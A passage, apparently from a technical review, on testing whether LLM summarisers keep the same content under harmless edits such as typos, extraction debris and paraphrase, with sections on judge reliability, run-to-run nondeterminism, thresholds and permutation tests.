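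Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, studied two small language models trained as judges, Themis and Prometheus, with 8 and 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o inserted a single error into summaries of news articles. Four kinds affected readability: wrong prepositions, wrong tenses, misspellings and a scrambled order. The other four affected the facts: swapped names, changed numbers or dates, wrong pronouns, and negations or opposites. Each judge read the article and a summary and gave a rating from 1 to 5. Vasava and Jiang used the expected rating,

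E = Σ r · P(r)

where P(r) is the probability that the model gives to rating r. A judge split evenly between 3 and 4 therefore has an expected rating of 3.5.

They wanted to trace how an error affects the rating inside the model, so they kept only pairs in which E moved by at least 0.05. About 50 to 70 per cent of the factual errors and 25 to 40 per cent of the readability errors passed this filter. The other 30 to 50 per cent of the factual errors hardly affected the rating. Faulty test material is unlikely to explain this, because in manual checks 19 or 20 of every 20 pairs usually contained the intended error. Such a weak reaction to wrong facts is a flaw in a comparator of content, although a weak reaction to misspellings is welcome.

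Among the pairs that passed the filter, Themis typically gave a rating of 2 after a swapped name and 3 after a changed number. A tester who treated 3 as a pass would miss many wrong vote counts. However, Vasava and Jiang did not try to make the errors equally serious, so the changed numbers may have been milder mistakes. Both judges are far smaller than today's leading models, and they gave an overall rating instead of comparing two short texts for differences.

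Several other results are reasons for caution:

- In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), researchers inserted increasing numbers of factual errors into answers and measured how closely the scores fell in step. Language-model judges generally did worse than the other methods, even with a reference answer to compare against.
- In *ReFACT* (2025), GPT-4o reached an accuracy of only 0.60 when comparing scientific texts to find the faulty one. This takes subject knowledge that a comparison of two summaries often doesn't require.
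- He and colleagues tested UniEval, which scores a summary by a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about it. A worthless text that merely declared itself a coherent, consistent and relevant summary scored 0.905. Real human summaries averaged 0.864.

The most troublesome result for robustness tests comes from *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), in which researchers swapped the true reference for a false one and had judges compare an answer with it. The judges, including GPT-4o, often rejected answers that matched the false reference, probably because what a model learned in training interferes with the comparison. A judge has no prior knowledge of the invented Elm Street library, but if a tester edits a story to move the Eiffel Tower to Madrid, the judge may mark a correct summary of the edited story as wrong.

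### Human ratings in six Indian languages

Most of this evidence is in English. In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025) tested 29 automatic measures in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Marathi and Gujarati. Three models summarised 150 BBC articles in each language, and two native speakers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, focus, coverage and coherence. The researchers discarded summaries on which the raters disagreed strongly, leaving 2,571.

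They then calculated how closely each measure's scores followed the human ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. Language-model judges were among the best, but no measure did well:

| Measure | Faithfulness | Coverage | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge (English instruction) | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| ROUGE-2 (recall) | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
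| BERTScore | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

A correlation of 0.26 means that the measure accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in human ratings. ROUGE had an advantage, because the table gives the result for the best of 48 versions, chosen on the same data. Disagreement between the raters explains part of the weak correlation but surely not all of it, as their faithfulness ratings correlated with each other at between 0.45 and 0.85, depending on the language. Most measures ranked the three summarising models in the same order as people did, but this is weak evidence in their favour because three models can be ranked in only six ways.

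Kulkarni and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the human-written summaries, and kept only the paraphrases that two native speakers approved. The scores of COMET, a measure trained on human ratings of translations, barely changed, as they should. But when the researchers negated a verb, COMET's scores fell sharply in Tamil and Telugu and stayed fairly stable in the other four languages. Checking COMET only in Tamil would therefore not have shown that it could miss a negation in Hindi.

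### Agreement and faithfulness

ROUGE and BERTScore compare one summary with another, whereas the raters in the Indian-language study judged whether a summary was faithful to the article. This mismatch probably explains some of the low correlations. It is easy to make the same mistake in a robustness test by confusing agreement between two summaries with the faithfulness of each to its own document.

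The table shows how the answers can differ. The tester misspelled "library" in the story for the first two rows and changed the vote to 5–4 for the last two.

| Summary of the source text | Summary of the edited text | Do they agree? | Are they faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The council voted 7 to 2 to close the Elm Street library." | "Councillor Maria Ortiz opposed closing the Elm Street library, which opened in 1962." | No | Both |
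| "The council will close the library because few people use it." | "Low visitor numbers have led the council to shut the library." | Yes | Neither |
| "The council voted 7 to 2 to close the library." | "The council voted 7 to 2 to close the library." | Yes | Only the first |
| "The council voted 7 to 2 to close the library." | "The council voted 5 to 4 to close the library." | No | Both |

In the first row, both summaries are accurate but select different facts. An agreement check reports a difference, and the tester still has to decide whether it matters, especially as ordinary variation between runs could produce the same pair without any typo. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) makes the same point about question answering, where several answers can be adequate even though they differ in meaning. In the second row, both summaries contain the same invented reason, so they pass the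 agreement check, just as a classifier would if it gave the same wrong label twice.

The two checks also need different methods. Two summaries agree if each entails the other, but a faithful summary only has to be entailed by its document, since it can't be expected to entail the whole document. Length is also a bigger obstacle when checking faithfulness. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) describes an entailment model that accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) for both texts together. By default, the software cuts off the end of an over-long input, where the summary is, so the result may be based on only part of the summary.

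### Seven edits that should not change a faithfulness score

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested six measures of faithfulness on long documents. They used 260 human-written summaries of science fiction stories, 351 of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, and 100 long answers based on computer science papers. The documents averaged between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens. For each sentence in a summary, a program found the most similar passages in the document, scored the sentence against each passage and kept the highest score. The summary's score was the average of its sentences' scores.

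GPT-4o then edited every summary in seven ways: paraphrasing it, simplifying it, replacing words with synonyms, using a less varied vocabulary, adding logically equivalent negations, shortening it, and inserting an unrelated sentence from the document. None of these edits should make a faithful summary unfaithful, so the scores should stay the same. These are the average scores of four of the measures on the legal summaries:

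| Measure | Unedited | Paraphrased | Shortened | Sentence inserted | Negations added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

AlignScore fell by more than a quarter after a paraphrase, which would cause many false alarms in a robustness test. MiniCheck and UniEval were much steadier, except on the negations.

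I doubt that the drop in scores after negation is a weakness of the measures, although Mujahid and colleagues treat it as one. An entailment model classified 54 to 68 per cent of the sentences in the negated summaries as contradicting the original summary, compared with at most about 5 per cent for any other edit. Mujahid and colleagues reply that a sentence can look contradictory on its own while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. But in their printed example, negation changes a statement that certain programs "learn from observations of fluid dynamics" into a statement that they do not. The new summary is false, and a good measure should give it a lower score. If many of the negated summaries are like this, MiniCheck and UniEval behaved correctly, and AlignScore would be the measure to worry about, because its average on the science fiction stories rose slightly after negation, from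 0.18 to 0.20.

To find out whether a comparator measures faithfulness to the document or agreement between summaries, a tester can shorten a summary or insert a sentence from the document. Both edits change which facts the summary contains but should leave it faithful. A faithfulness measure should therefore give the same score as before, while an agreement check should report a difference.

### Setting the threshold

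Any comparator that gives a score needs a threshold, and frameworks such as METAL and LLMORPH depend on one as well. A tester can calibrate it on pairs that people have judged:

1. Collect a few hundred pairs of summaries of the kind the test will produce. Include heavy paraphrases and pairs that differ in one number, name or "not".
2. Ask two people to label each pair "same facts" or "different facts" independently, and settle their disagreements.
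3. Run the comparator on every pair.
4. For each possible threshold, count the same-fact pairs it would reject (false alarms) and the different-fact pairs it would accept (misses).
5. Choose a threshold, and measure its error rates again on pairs that played no part in the choice.

Suppose people have labelled 200 pairs, and a comparator produces these results (the figures are illustrative):

| Threshold | False alarms among 100 same-fact pairs | Misses among 100 different-fact pairs |
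|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 71 |
| 0.90 | 22 | 46 |
| 0.95 | 58 | 19 |

A threshold of 0.90 gives the fewest total errors. But half of these pairs contain a real difference, which would be unusual in a test with harmless typos. If only 50 out of 1,000 pairs in the real test differed, the comparator would correctly flag 27 of them and wrongly flag 209 of the other 950, so only about one alarm in nine would be real. The best threshold depends on how common real differences are and how much time the tester has to read alarms.

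The match score also depends on length. One wrong claim out of four gives a match of 0.75, and one out of twenty gives 0.95, although the error may be just as serious. With a threshold of 0.90, the tester would catch the error in the short summary and miss it in the long one. Averaging over sentences has the same effect. The legal summaries in Mujahid and colleagues' study had about four sentences each and the computer science answers about 43, so a single false sentence could lower the average by roughly a quarter in a legal summary and a fortieth in a computer science answer.

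The subject of a document affects the score at least as much as the length of the summary. MiniCheck's average score for unedited summaries was 0.84 for the legal judgments, 0.56 for the science fiction and 0.32 for the computer science answers. With a threshold of 0.5, the average unedited legal summary would pass and the average unedited computer science summary would fail. Nobody rated these summaries for faithfulness by hand, so real errors may account for part of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it. A tester with several kinds of document should calibrate the threshold separately for each kind, and for short and long summaries of each kind. If there are too few labelled pairs for that, failing any pair with a contradicted claim is a better rule than a shared threshold, because it does not become more lenient as summaries get longer.

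## How is a reaction to the edit told apart from ordinary variation between runs?

A summariser may pick different facts on two runs over the same unchanged story, so even a perfect comparator can mislead a tester. Suppose the summary of the original library story mentions the repairs and the summary of the misspelled copy does not. The typo may not have caused the omission. To find out, the tester has to know how often summaries of the unedited story leave out the repairs.

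### Why the same document gives different summaries

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and usually picks a token at random in proportion to them. This random choice is called sampling, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how random it is:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i. Suppose that after "The council voted", the token "7" has a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1 and "to" has 0.4. Choosing "7" leads to a summary with the vote count, and choosing "to" probably leads to one without it, so a single random choice can decide whether a fact appears. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "7" rises to 0.69. At temperature 0, the model always takes the token with the highest score.

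A model at temperature zero should give the same summary every time, but often it doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

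The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that such small differences can swap the top two tokens when they are nearly tied, after which the model is continuing a different text.

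Thinking Machines Lab traced variation between runs to the number of requests from other users that the server processed in the same batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order of additions in the model's calculations. People often blame the order in which parallel parts of a graphics chip finish their work, but when the lab ran one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, every result was identical. After the researchers rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were the same. In a separate speed test, their deterministic version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

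Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sampling, does not remove differences caused by rounding. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), removing those requires deterministic calculation and a server whose results don't depend on how requests are batched. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that rounding shifts the token probabilities, so it may also matter at higher temperatures.

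Someone who tests a commercial model over the internet usually has no control over the server, and providers change their systems without notice. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns against treating temperature zero as a guarantee of reproducibility and recommends archiving the raw outputs. A tester should also mix the original and edited documents and run them in random order. If all the originals run on Monday and all the edited copies on Friday, an update on Wednesday will look like a reaction to typos.

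A fully deterministic system removes the variation between runs, but its reaction to a typo may not be specific to that typo. "Libary" consists of different tokens from "library", which slightly changes the scores of everything that follows and may tip a near-tie between "7" and "to". The typo caused the new summary in the sense that the summary would not have changed without it, but a harmless extra space might have had the same effect. Also, if users run the summariser with sampling switched on, a test at temperature zero examines a setting they never use.

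### Why one pair of summaries proves little

The usual test compares one summary of the original with one summary of the edited copy. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, object that each summary is only one of many possible outputs, so a difference between them could come from the edit or from chance.

Luck can account for a lot. In *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025), researchers had a language model extract the content of the same interview ten times, and one limitation that came up in the interview appeared in only seven of the ten results. If a summariser includes a fact in 70 per cent of its runs, two runs disagree about that fact with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A tester who compared single summaries would report a reaction to the edit in 42 per cent of tests, even if the edit did nothing.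 (The researchers varied the temperature between runs, so 70 per cent is only a rough guide to what happens at a fixed setting.)

Agreement between a summary of the original text and a summary of the edited text is also weak evidence that the edit had no effect. If an edit reduced the share of summaries that mention the repairs from 90 per cent to 60 per cent, both summaries would still mention them in more than half of all such pairs.

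### How much summaries vary

The most extensive measurement of variation between runs comes from *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested three small models, Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (3 billion), on 32 news articles, 32 medical papers and 32 judgments of the Indian Supreme Court. Each model summarised each document 100 times with the same instruction and default settings, for a total of 28,800 summaries. The researchers used BERTScore to measure each summary's similarity to a human-written reference and AlignScore to measure its faithfulness to the document. They also measured the cosine similarity between all pairs of summaries of the same document.

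Their "stability coefficient" for a document is 1 minus the gap between the highest and lowest scores among its 100 summaries. A model's coefficient for a set of documents is the lowest coefficient of any document in the set. The table instead gives the largest gap for any document, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Documents and measure | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, BERTScore | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
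| News, AlignScore | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Medical, BERTScore | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Medical, AlignScore | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Legal, BERTScore | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Legal, AlignScore | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

For at least one news article, then, every model wrote one summary that AlignScore rated almost perfectly faithful and another that it rated almost completely unfaithful. But each figure is the worst case among 3,200 summaries, so adding runs can increase it but not reduce it. Part of the gap probably also comes from AlignScore's sensitivity to paraphrase.

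The results for one typical-looking news article give a better idea of the ordinary spread. Gemma 3's faithfulness scores averaged 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Its summaries had an average cosine similarity to each other of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for Qwen and 0.66 for Llama. Gemma was the most consistent of the three by most measures. Bhatnagar and colleagues describe all three models as trained to follow instructions, but their link for Llama leads to the version without that training. If they ran that version, it would help explain Llama's poor results.

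They also found that the amount of variation differed significantly between documents, for every model and every measure. This matters more for robustness tests, because a tester can't measure the variation on a few documents and apply the figure to the rest. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* reports a similar result in medicine, where answers varied more for standard exam questions than for real cases of rare disease.

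Larger models' summaries also vary between runs. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) studied the summaries an AI agent makes of its own conversation history when the history gets too long. Four models summarised histories of different lengths, ten times each, with sampling switched on. "Length variation" in the table is the standard deviation of the summary's length divided by its average length.

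| Model | Similarity, 4,000 tokens | Similarity, 96,000 tokens | Length variation, 4,000 tokens | Length variation, 96,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.78 | 0.62 | 25% | 43% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.83 | 0.62 | 20% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.47 | 34% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.73 | 0.49 | 24% | 172% |

Consistency did not fall steadily with length. The 120-billion-parameter model, for example, was more consistent at 8,000 tokens than at 4,000, but every model was least consistent in content at the longest length. A figure of 172 per cent means that one or two of the ten summaries were many times longer than the others, so it may reflect a rare breakdown more than a general tendency. The models in both studies are well behind today's best, and neither study measured how much the newest ones vary.

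### Comparing within and across the two sets

Researchers can summarise each version of the document several times and check whether summaries of different versions differ more than summaries of the same version. Five summaries of each version give ten pairs from the original, ten from the edited version and 25 with one summary from each. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) used the same all-pairs design to compare five book summaries that a model wrote from memory with five that it wrote from the text.

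The tester then measures the distance between the two summaries in every pair, with whichever comparator has done best on pairs that people have judged, and calculates

excess = 2 × (mean distance across) − (mean distance within original) − (mean distance within edited)

Suppose the mean distance is 0.20 within the original set, 0.24 within the edited set and 0.25 across the sets. The excess is 2 × 0.25 − 0.20 − 0.24 = 0.06. If the edit had no effect, all three means would be about equal and the excess would be close to zero, or even slightly negative by chance. A tester who looked only at the mean across the sets would report a difference of 0.25, most of which is ordinary variation between runs.

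Statisticians know this quantity as a form of energy distance, which Gábor Székely introduced in 1985. It has a blind spot when the distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Write a and b for the average embeddings of the two sets, with every embedding first scaled to length 1. Over many runs, the mean distance is 1 − |a|² within the original set, 1 − |b|² within the edited set and 1 − a · b across them, so the excess is

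2(1 − a · b) − (1 − |a|²) − (1 − |b|²) = |a − b|²

This measure depends only on how far the average has moved, so it would stay at zero if an edit made the summaries more erratic without moving their average. The tester should therefore also report the two within-set means, here 0.20 and 0.24, because a large rise from one to the other is also a reaction to the edit.

### Could 0.06 be luck?

With only five runs of each version, an excess of 0.06 may be an accident. A permutation test can check this without any assumptions about how the distances are distributed:

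1. Put all ten summaries in one pool and ignore which version each came from.
2. Split the pool into two groups of five in every possible way. There are 252 ways.
3. Calculate the excess for each split.
4. Count the splits with an excess at least as large as the real one, including the real split itself, and divide by 252.

The p-value is the probability of an excess at least this large if the edit made no difference. If 30 of the 252 splits reach 0.06, the p-value is 30/252, or about 0.12, which is weak evidence of a reaction.

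With five runs of each version, the p-value can't be below 2/252, or 0.008. Swapping the two groups leaves the excess unchanged, so each split has a mirror image with the same value, and the real split and its mirror image both count towards the p-value. With four runs of each version, the minimum is 2/70, or 0.03. With three, it is 2/20, or 0.10, so the test can't reach the customary level of 0.05, however strongly the model reacts.

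The test should shuffle the summaries rather than the distances, because the distances are not independent. The ten summaries produce 45 distances, and one odd summary affects nine of them. Rauba and colleagues make this point about their own similar method, which measures how much the distribution of similarities within the original set differs from the distribution across the sets, and then shuffles the outputs.

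In one experiment, they put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a medical question and checked whether the answers changed. For GPT-4, the four medical roles had measured effects between 0.20 and 0.25, none of them statistically significant. The comedian role had a statistically significant effect of 0.32. A tester who saw only the 0.22 for "doctor" might have taken it for a real effect, though it is about what chance produces. They also found that changes were harder to detect with longer inputs, which is consistent with the greater variation Cim and colleagues measured on long histories.

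### Many documents and many edits

A test on one document shows only whether the model reacts to the edit there. To find out whether it reacts to typos in general, the tester makes the same kind of edit in, say, 100 documents, calculates the excess for each, and averages the 100 values. The permutation test then shuffles the summaries only within each document and recalculates the average each time. Trying every combination would take far too long, but a few thousand random ones are enough.

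When results are pooled across documents, adding documents is usually more useful than adding runs for a claim about typos in general. A thousand summaries could cover 100 documents with five runs of each version, or 250 documents with two. Two runs are the minimum for a within-set distance and are too few to judge a single document, but pooling 250 documents can reveal small effects that recur across them. The average can still hide a large reaction in one document, so the tester should also look at the largest individual values.

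Testing many kinds of edit raises the risk of a false positive. In ten independent tests of edits that have no effect, each with a threshold of 0.05, the probability of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 for ten edits. Five runs of each version on one document cannot meet this threshold, because their lowest possible p-value is 0.008. The tester would need to pool documents or use six runs of each version, which lowers the minimum to 2/924, or 0.002.

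The experiment with roles shows how much correcting for multiple tests can matter. Rauba and colleagues tested eight roles on nine models, and 18 of the 72 results were significant at the 0.05 level. Chance alone would produce three or four. After Bonferroni's correction for all 72 tests, at most two results remain significant, both for the comedian role. The correction is strict and surely discards some real effects too, and they mention less conservative alternatives.

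A test may also find no reaction because it is too weak to detect one. Rauba and colleagues guard against this by testing two groups of edits to prompts about heart disease. One group changed details that should not affect the recommendation, such as the patient's name, and the other changed details that should, such as the cholesterol level. If a test of a summariser can't detect a reaction to an edit that reverses the council's decision, then finding no reaction to typos isn't evidence that typos have no effect.

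### A simpler version with a threshold

Many testers only want to know how often two summaries fail to match. They can run the comparator on pairs of summaries of the same unedited document, and on pairs with one summary of the original and one of the edited copy. If 12 per cent of the unedited pairs and 15 per cent of the edited pairs cross the threshold for "different", ordinary variation between runs accounts for about 12 of the 15 percentage points and the edit for about 3.

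The subtraction also removes much of the comparator's own error, because a comparator that wrongly rejects heavy paraphrases will do so at about the same rate in both groups. METAL instead deals with variation between runs by repeating its runs, and LLMORPH does so by rerunning failed tests.

The difference between the two rates is less certain than either rate. With 1,000 independent pairs in each group, the margin of error on the 3-point difference is about 3 points either way, so the true effect could be close to zero or close to 6 points. With 200 pairs in each group, the margin is nearly 7 points, so the result is almost uninformative. Subtracting the rates also doesn't show which of the edited pairs failed because of the edit.

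### Rare errors and unstable summaries

Average scores can stay the same between runs while individual outputs change. In *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation* (2026), a model summarised pieces of program code five times. Individual summaries varied in phrasing and length, but their average similarity to human-written summaries stayed about the same. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* reports similar overall scores for three runs of a classification task, but any two runs disagreed on 14 to 20 of the 408 labels. A changed label may matter more to an individual patient than the overall score does.

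Rare but serious errors are the hardest to catch. Suppose a typo causes one summary in 100 to say, wrongly, that the council voted to keep the library open. Five runs will miss this error 95 per cent of the time, and even in a much larger test it will barely raise the excess. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once. A tester who worries about such errors should check every summary in both sets for faithfulness, and compare the number of serious errors as well as the average distance.

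Summaries can vary between runs without being faulty. *References Matter* (2025) found more variation between summaries by different people than between summaries by different language models. Variation is a fault when some of the runs are unfaithful, or when a fact that any good summary needs appears in only some of them. It can also be a fault because of how people use the summaries. Bhatnagar and colleagues give the example of a legal team whose members prepare the same case from different summaries and reach different conclusions. When an agent replaces its history with a summary, any fact missing from the summary is lost for the rest of the task.

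Results should report the variation between runs on unedited documents alongside the effect of the edit. For example, a typo might raise the share of mismatched pairs of summaries from 2 to 5 per cent for one summariser and from 40 to 43 per cent for another. The increase is 3 points in both cases, but few people would want to rely on the second summariser, because its summaries often differ even without an edit.

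## Which edits should leave the content of a summary unchanged?

An invariance relation applies to an edit only if the same summaries would be good for both the original and the edited text. Most typos, stray web links and paraphrases meet this condition, as do many reorderings, but edits of any kind can fail it.

### Typing errors

The content of a summary should stay the same if readers would automatically correct every misspelling in the article, as they would with "libary". But hitting a neighbouring key can also turn "Elm Street" into "Elk Street". The library story names the street only once, so readers couldn't tell that this was a mistake, and a summary that says "Elk Street" is correct. If a longer article mentioned Elm Street five more times, readers would recognise the typo, and the summary should still say "Elm Street".

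Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a program that imitates human typing errors. It picks words at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of their length, so "library" is nearly twice as likely to get a typo as "to". It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops one, or swaps two letters that are typed with different hands. It skips numbers because a typo in one can change a fact. Tests of summarisation should also leave names unchanged.

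How realistic the typos are affects the result. English speakers judged an average of 10 out of 15 sentences from this program to be natural, compared with fewer than 5 out of 15 when the typos weren't based on the keyboard layout. The models performed better with the realistic typos, possibly because their training data contained similar ones.

Typos easily disrupted older summarisers. In *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2023) inserted real misspellings from a look-up table into news items of about 70 words. BART, a summarisation model from before the chatbot era, did markedly worse on all four of their measures. In one example, changing "conference" to "confecence" turned a summary about a first-ever conference on cooperation into one about ministers meeting "in greece under heavy security", although the news item never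 mentions Greece.

In *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2024) compared older summarisers with chatbots on sets of news articles. They edited important words in the opening sentences of the first article and measured how often those sentences still appeared in the summary. When they inserted extra letters, the rate fell from 87 to 19 per cent for BART, but only from 93 to 91 per cent for GPT-3.5 and from 91 to 90 per cent for Claude Sonnet.

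The chatbots did much worse with homoglyphs, characters that look alike but have different codes, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". After Thota and Nilizadeh replaced words with homoglyph versions, the share was 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 65 per cent for Claude. A reader can't see this edit, so the relation should almost always hold. But part of the drop may come from the measurement. If the matching program compared characters, it would have counted a summary that restored the ordinary letters as an omission.

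Evidence on newer models comes from tasks other than summarisation. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They applied several word-level edits, including typos and split or merged words, to six sets of multiple-choice questions. The most damaging edit for each set lowered GPT-5's score by an average of 9.3 percentage points and Claude's by 6.5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Character typos alone lowered Claude's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2 per cent.

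Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems, translation, and judging whether one sentence follows from another, but they didn't test summarisation either. With typos in 10 per cent of the words, the Qwen models' average score on a reading test fell from over 50 to about 45, while their judgements about sentence pairs hardly changed.

Edits may harm summaries of long documents less than answers to short questions. One misread word can change the answer to a question, but a long article often repeats its main facts. Chen and colleagues likewise suggest that each word matters less in a longer document. Repetition would not protect a detail that the article mentions only once.

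### Debris from text extraction

A program that extracts an article from a web page may also pick up links, adverts or bits of code. These should not affect the summary. Krishna, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise*, imitated such errors by inserting lines of code, emoji, web addresses or random sentences at random points between a document's sentences. The inserted material made up 5 to 50 per cent of the resulting text.

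PEGASUS, a summarisation model, produced worse summaries when its input contained debris such as code or web addresses. The tests used versions with between 50 and 500 million parameters and covered two sets of news articles, a set of chat conversations and a set of Reddit posts. Quality fell almost steadily as the amount of debris increased, and the largest loss was 12 points of ROUGE-1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Code and random sentences did more damage than emoji and web addresses. Larger versions of the model were not consistently more robust.

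Some failures were obvious. When code made up half the text of the XSum news articles, the model's entire summary was a full stop for 145 of them, compared with one before the edit. For another 62, it wrote "All images are copyrighted." That sentence was the reference summary for 39 articles in the training data, so the model had apparently defaulted to a common training example.

A subtler failure involved a report that British industrial and construction output had fallen in February. The original summary said that activity in both sectors had slowed. After Krishna and colleagues added web addresses to the report, the model wrote, "Here are some of the highlights from the latest economic data for the UK." Nothing in this sentence is false, so a faithfulness check would probably pass it. Only a comparison with the original summary reveals that it omits the slowdown.

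Krishna and colleagues then removed the debris with a filter that needed no examples of it. The filter gives each sentence the score

S = D₁ − D₀

where D₁ is the distance of the sentence's embedding from typical sentences in the model's training documents, and D₀ is its distance from ordinary web text. A high score means that the sentence looks more like general web text than like the documents the model knows. The filter deletes any sentence that scores higher than 99 per cent of the sentences in clean documents.

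The filter recovered over half the loss in 9 of the 16 combinations of dataset and type of debris, and up to 11 ROUGE-1 points. However, its threshold also removes about 1% of clean sentences. Because the filter deletes sentences that are unusual for the training data, it may remove the most newsworthy sentence in an article.

Debris should leave the content of a summary unchanged only if it is recognisably foreign to the text. In a chat between two programmers, a line of code may be what they are discussing, so the summary may need to cover it. If the extraction program mistakenly picks up a photo caption along with the library story, and the caption reads "The mayor, who will veto the closure", the summary should still mention the veto.

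Meaningless characters may have little effect on current models. Romanou and colleagues added spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of multiple-choice prompts. The worst version lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores by an average of 1.9 percentage points and GPT-5's by 0.8, but it lowered those of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6.

### Irrelevant sentences

A well-formed but unimportant sentence is harder to ignore than a web address because it looks like it belongs in the text. Under this relation, the summary should keep its content if the new sentence is not important enough to include. "The council met in Room 4" is a suitable addition to the library story, but not to a story about a wheelchair user who could not attend because Room 4 is upstairs.

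Whether a summary should stay the same also depends on how much text is added. In Krishna and colleagues' experiment, random sentences from the web lowered PEGASUS's ROUGE-1 score by about 10 points on the chat conversations. This was the largest average drop for any type of noise on that dataset, but the random sentences made up half of the text. Someone summarising a conversation with that many unrelated remarks might reasonably mention some of them. A tester who adds one sentence to a 30-sentence article can much more easily defend the expectation that the summary's content should not change.

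Adding an irrelevant sentence about Room 4 to the source text can cause the summary to include that irrelevant fact or to leave out a fact it would otherwise have included. The tester can easily count these two errors separately by splitting the summaries into single claims, because only the added sentence supports a claim about Room 4.

### Paraphrase

Rewording a document without changing its facts should leave the content of the summary the same. The smallest such edit swaps one word for a synonym. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that looks for the most damaging swap. It finds the word that gets the most attention from the model during summarisation, skipping the names of people and places. A language model proposes ten replacements, and the program picks the one that is expected to lower the probability of the reference summary the most.

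Changing one word per news item reduced the ROUGE-1 score of SSTIA, a version of BART with extra training, by 4.0 points. When the program changed 5 per cent of the tokens in CNN and Daily Mail articles, which are longer, another model's average ROUGE score fell by 7.3 points.

Not all of these swaps kept the meaning. The program replaced "wildfire" with "bonfire" in a story about a fire near a ski resort in Sun Valley. SSTIA then wrote that winds were pushing a "bonfire closer to california ski resort". "Bonfire" matches the edited story, so the invariance test gives no valid result for it. "California" is a real error, because the story doesn't mention the state and the reference summary places the fire in Idaho. A tester can therefore still find a fault after an invalid edit, but only by checking the summary against the edited document.

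Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing*, reworded only the sentences that matter most to the summary. Their method works as follows:

1. Take each sentence of a human-written reference summary and find the most similar sentence in the article, giving rare words more weight.
2. Have Llama 2 13B paraphrase those article sentences, and put the paraphrases back in the same places.
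3. Have a model summarise both versions of the article.
4. Score both summaries against the human-written reference.

They tested four language models on two sets of news articles with reference summaries (CNN/DailyMail and XSum), a collection called News originally built for detecting fake news, and Reddit posts. The table gives the percentage change in ROUGE-2, followed by the change in BERTScore.

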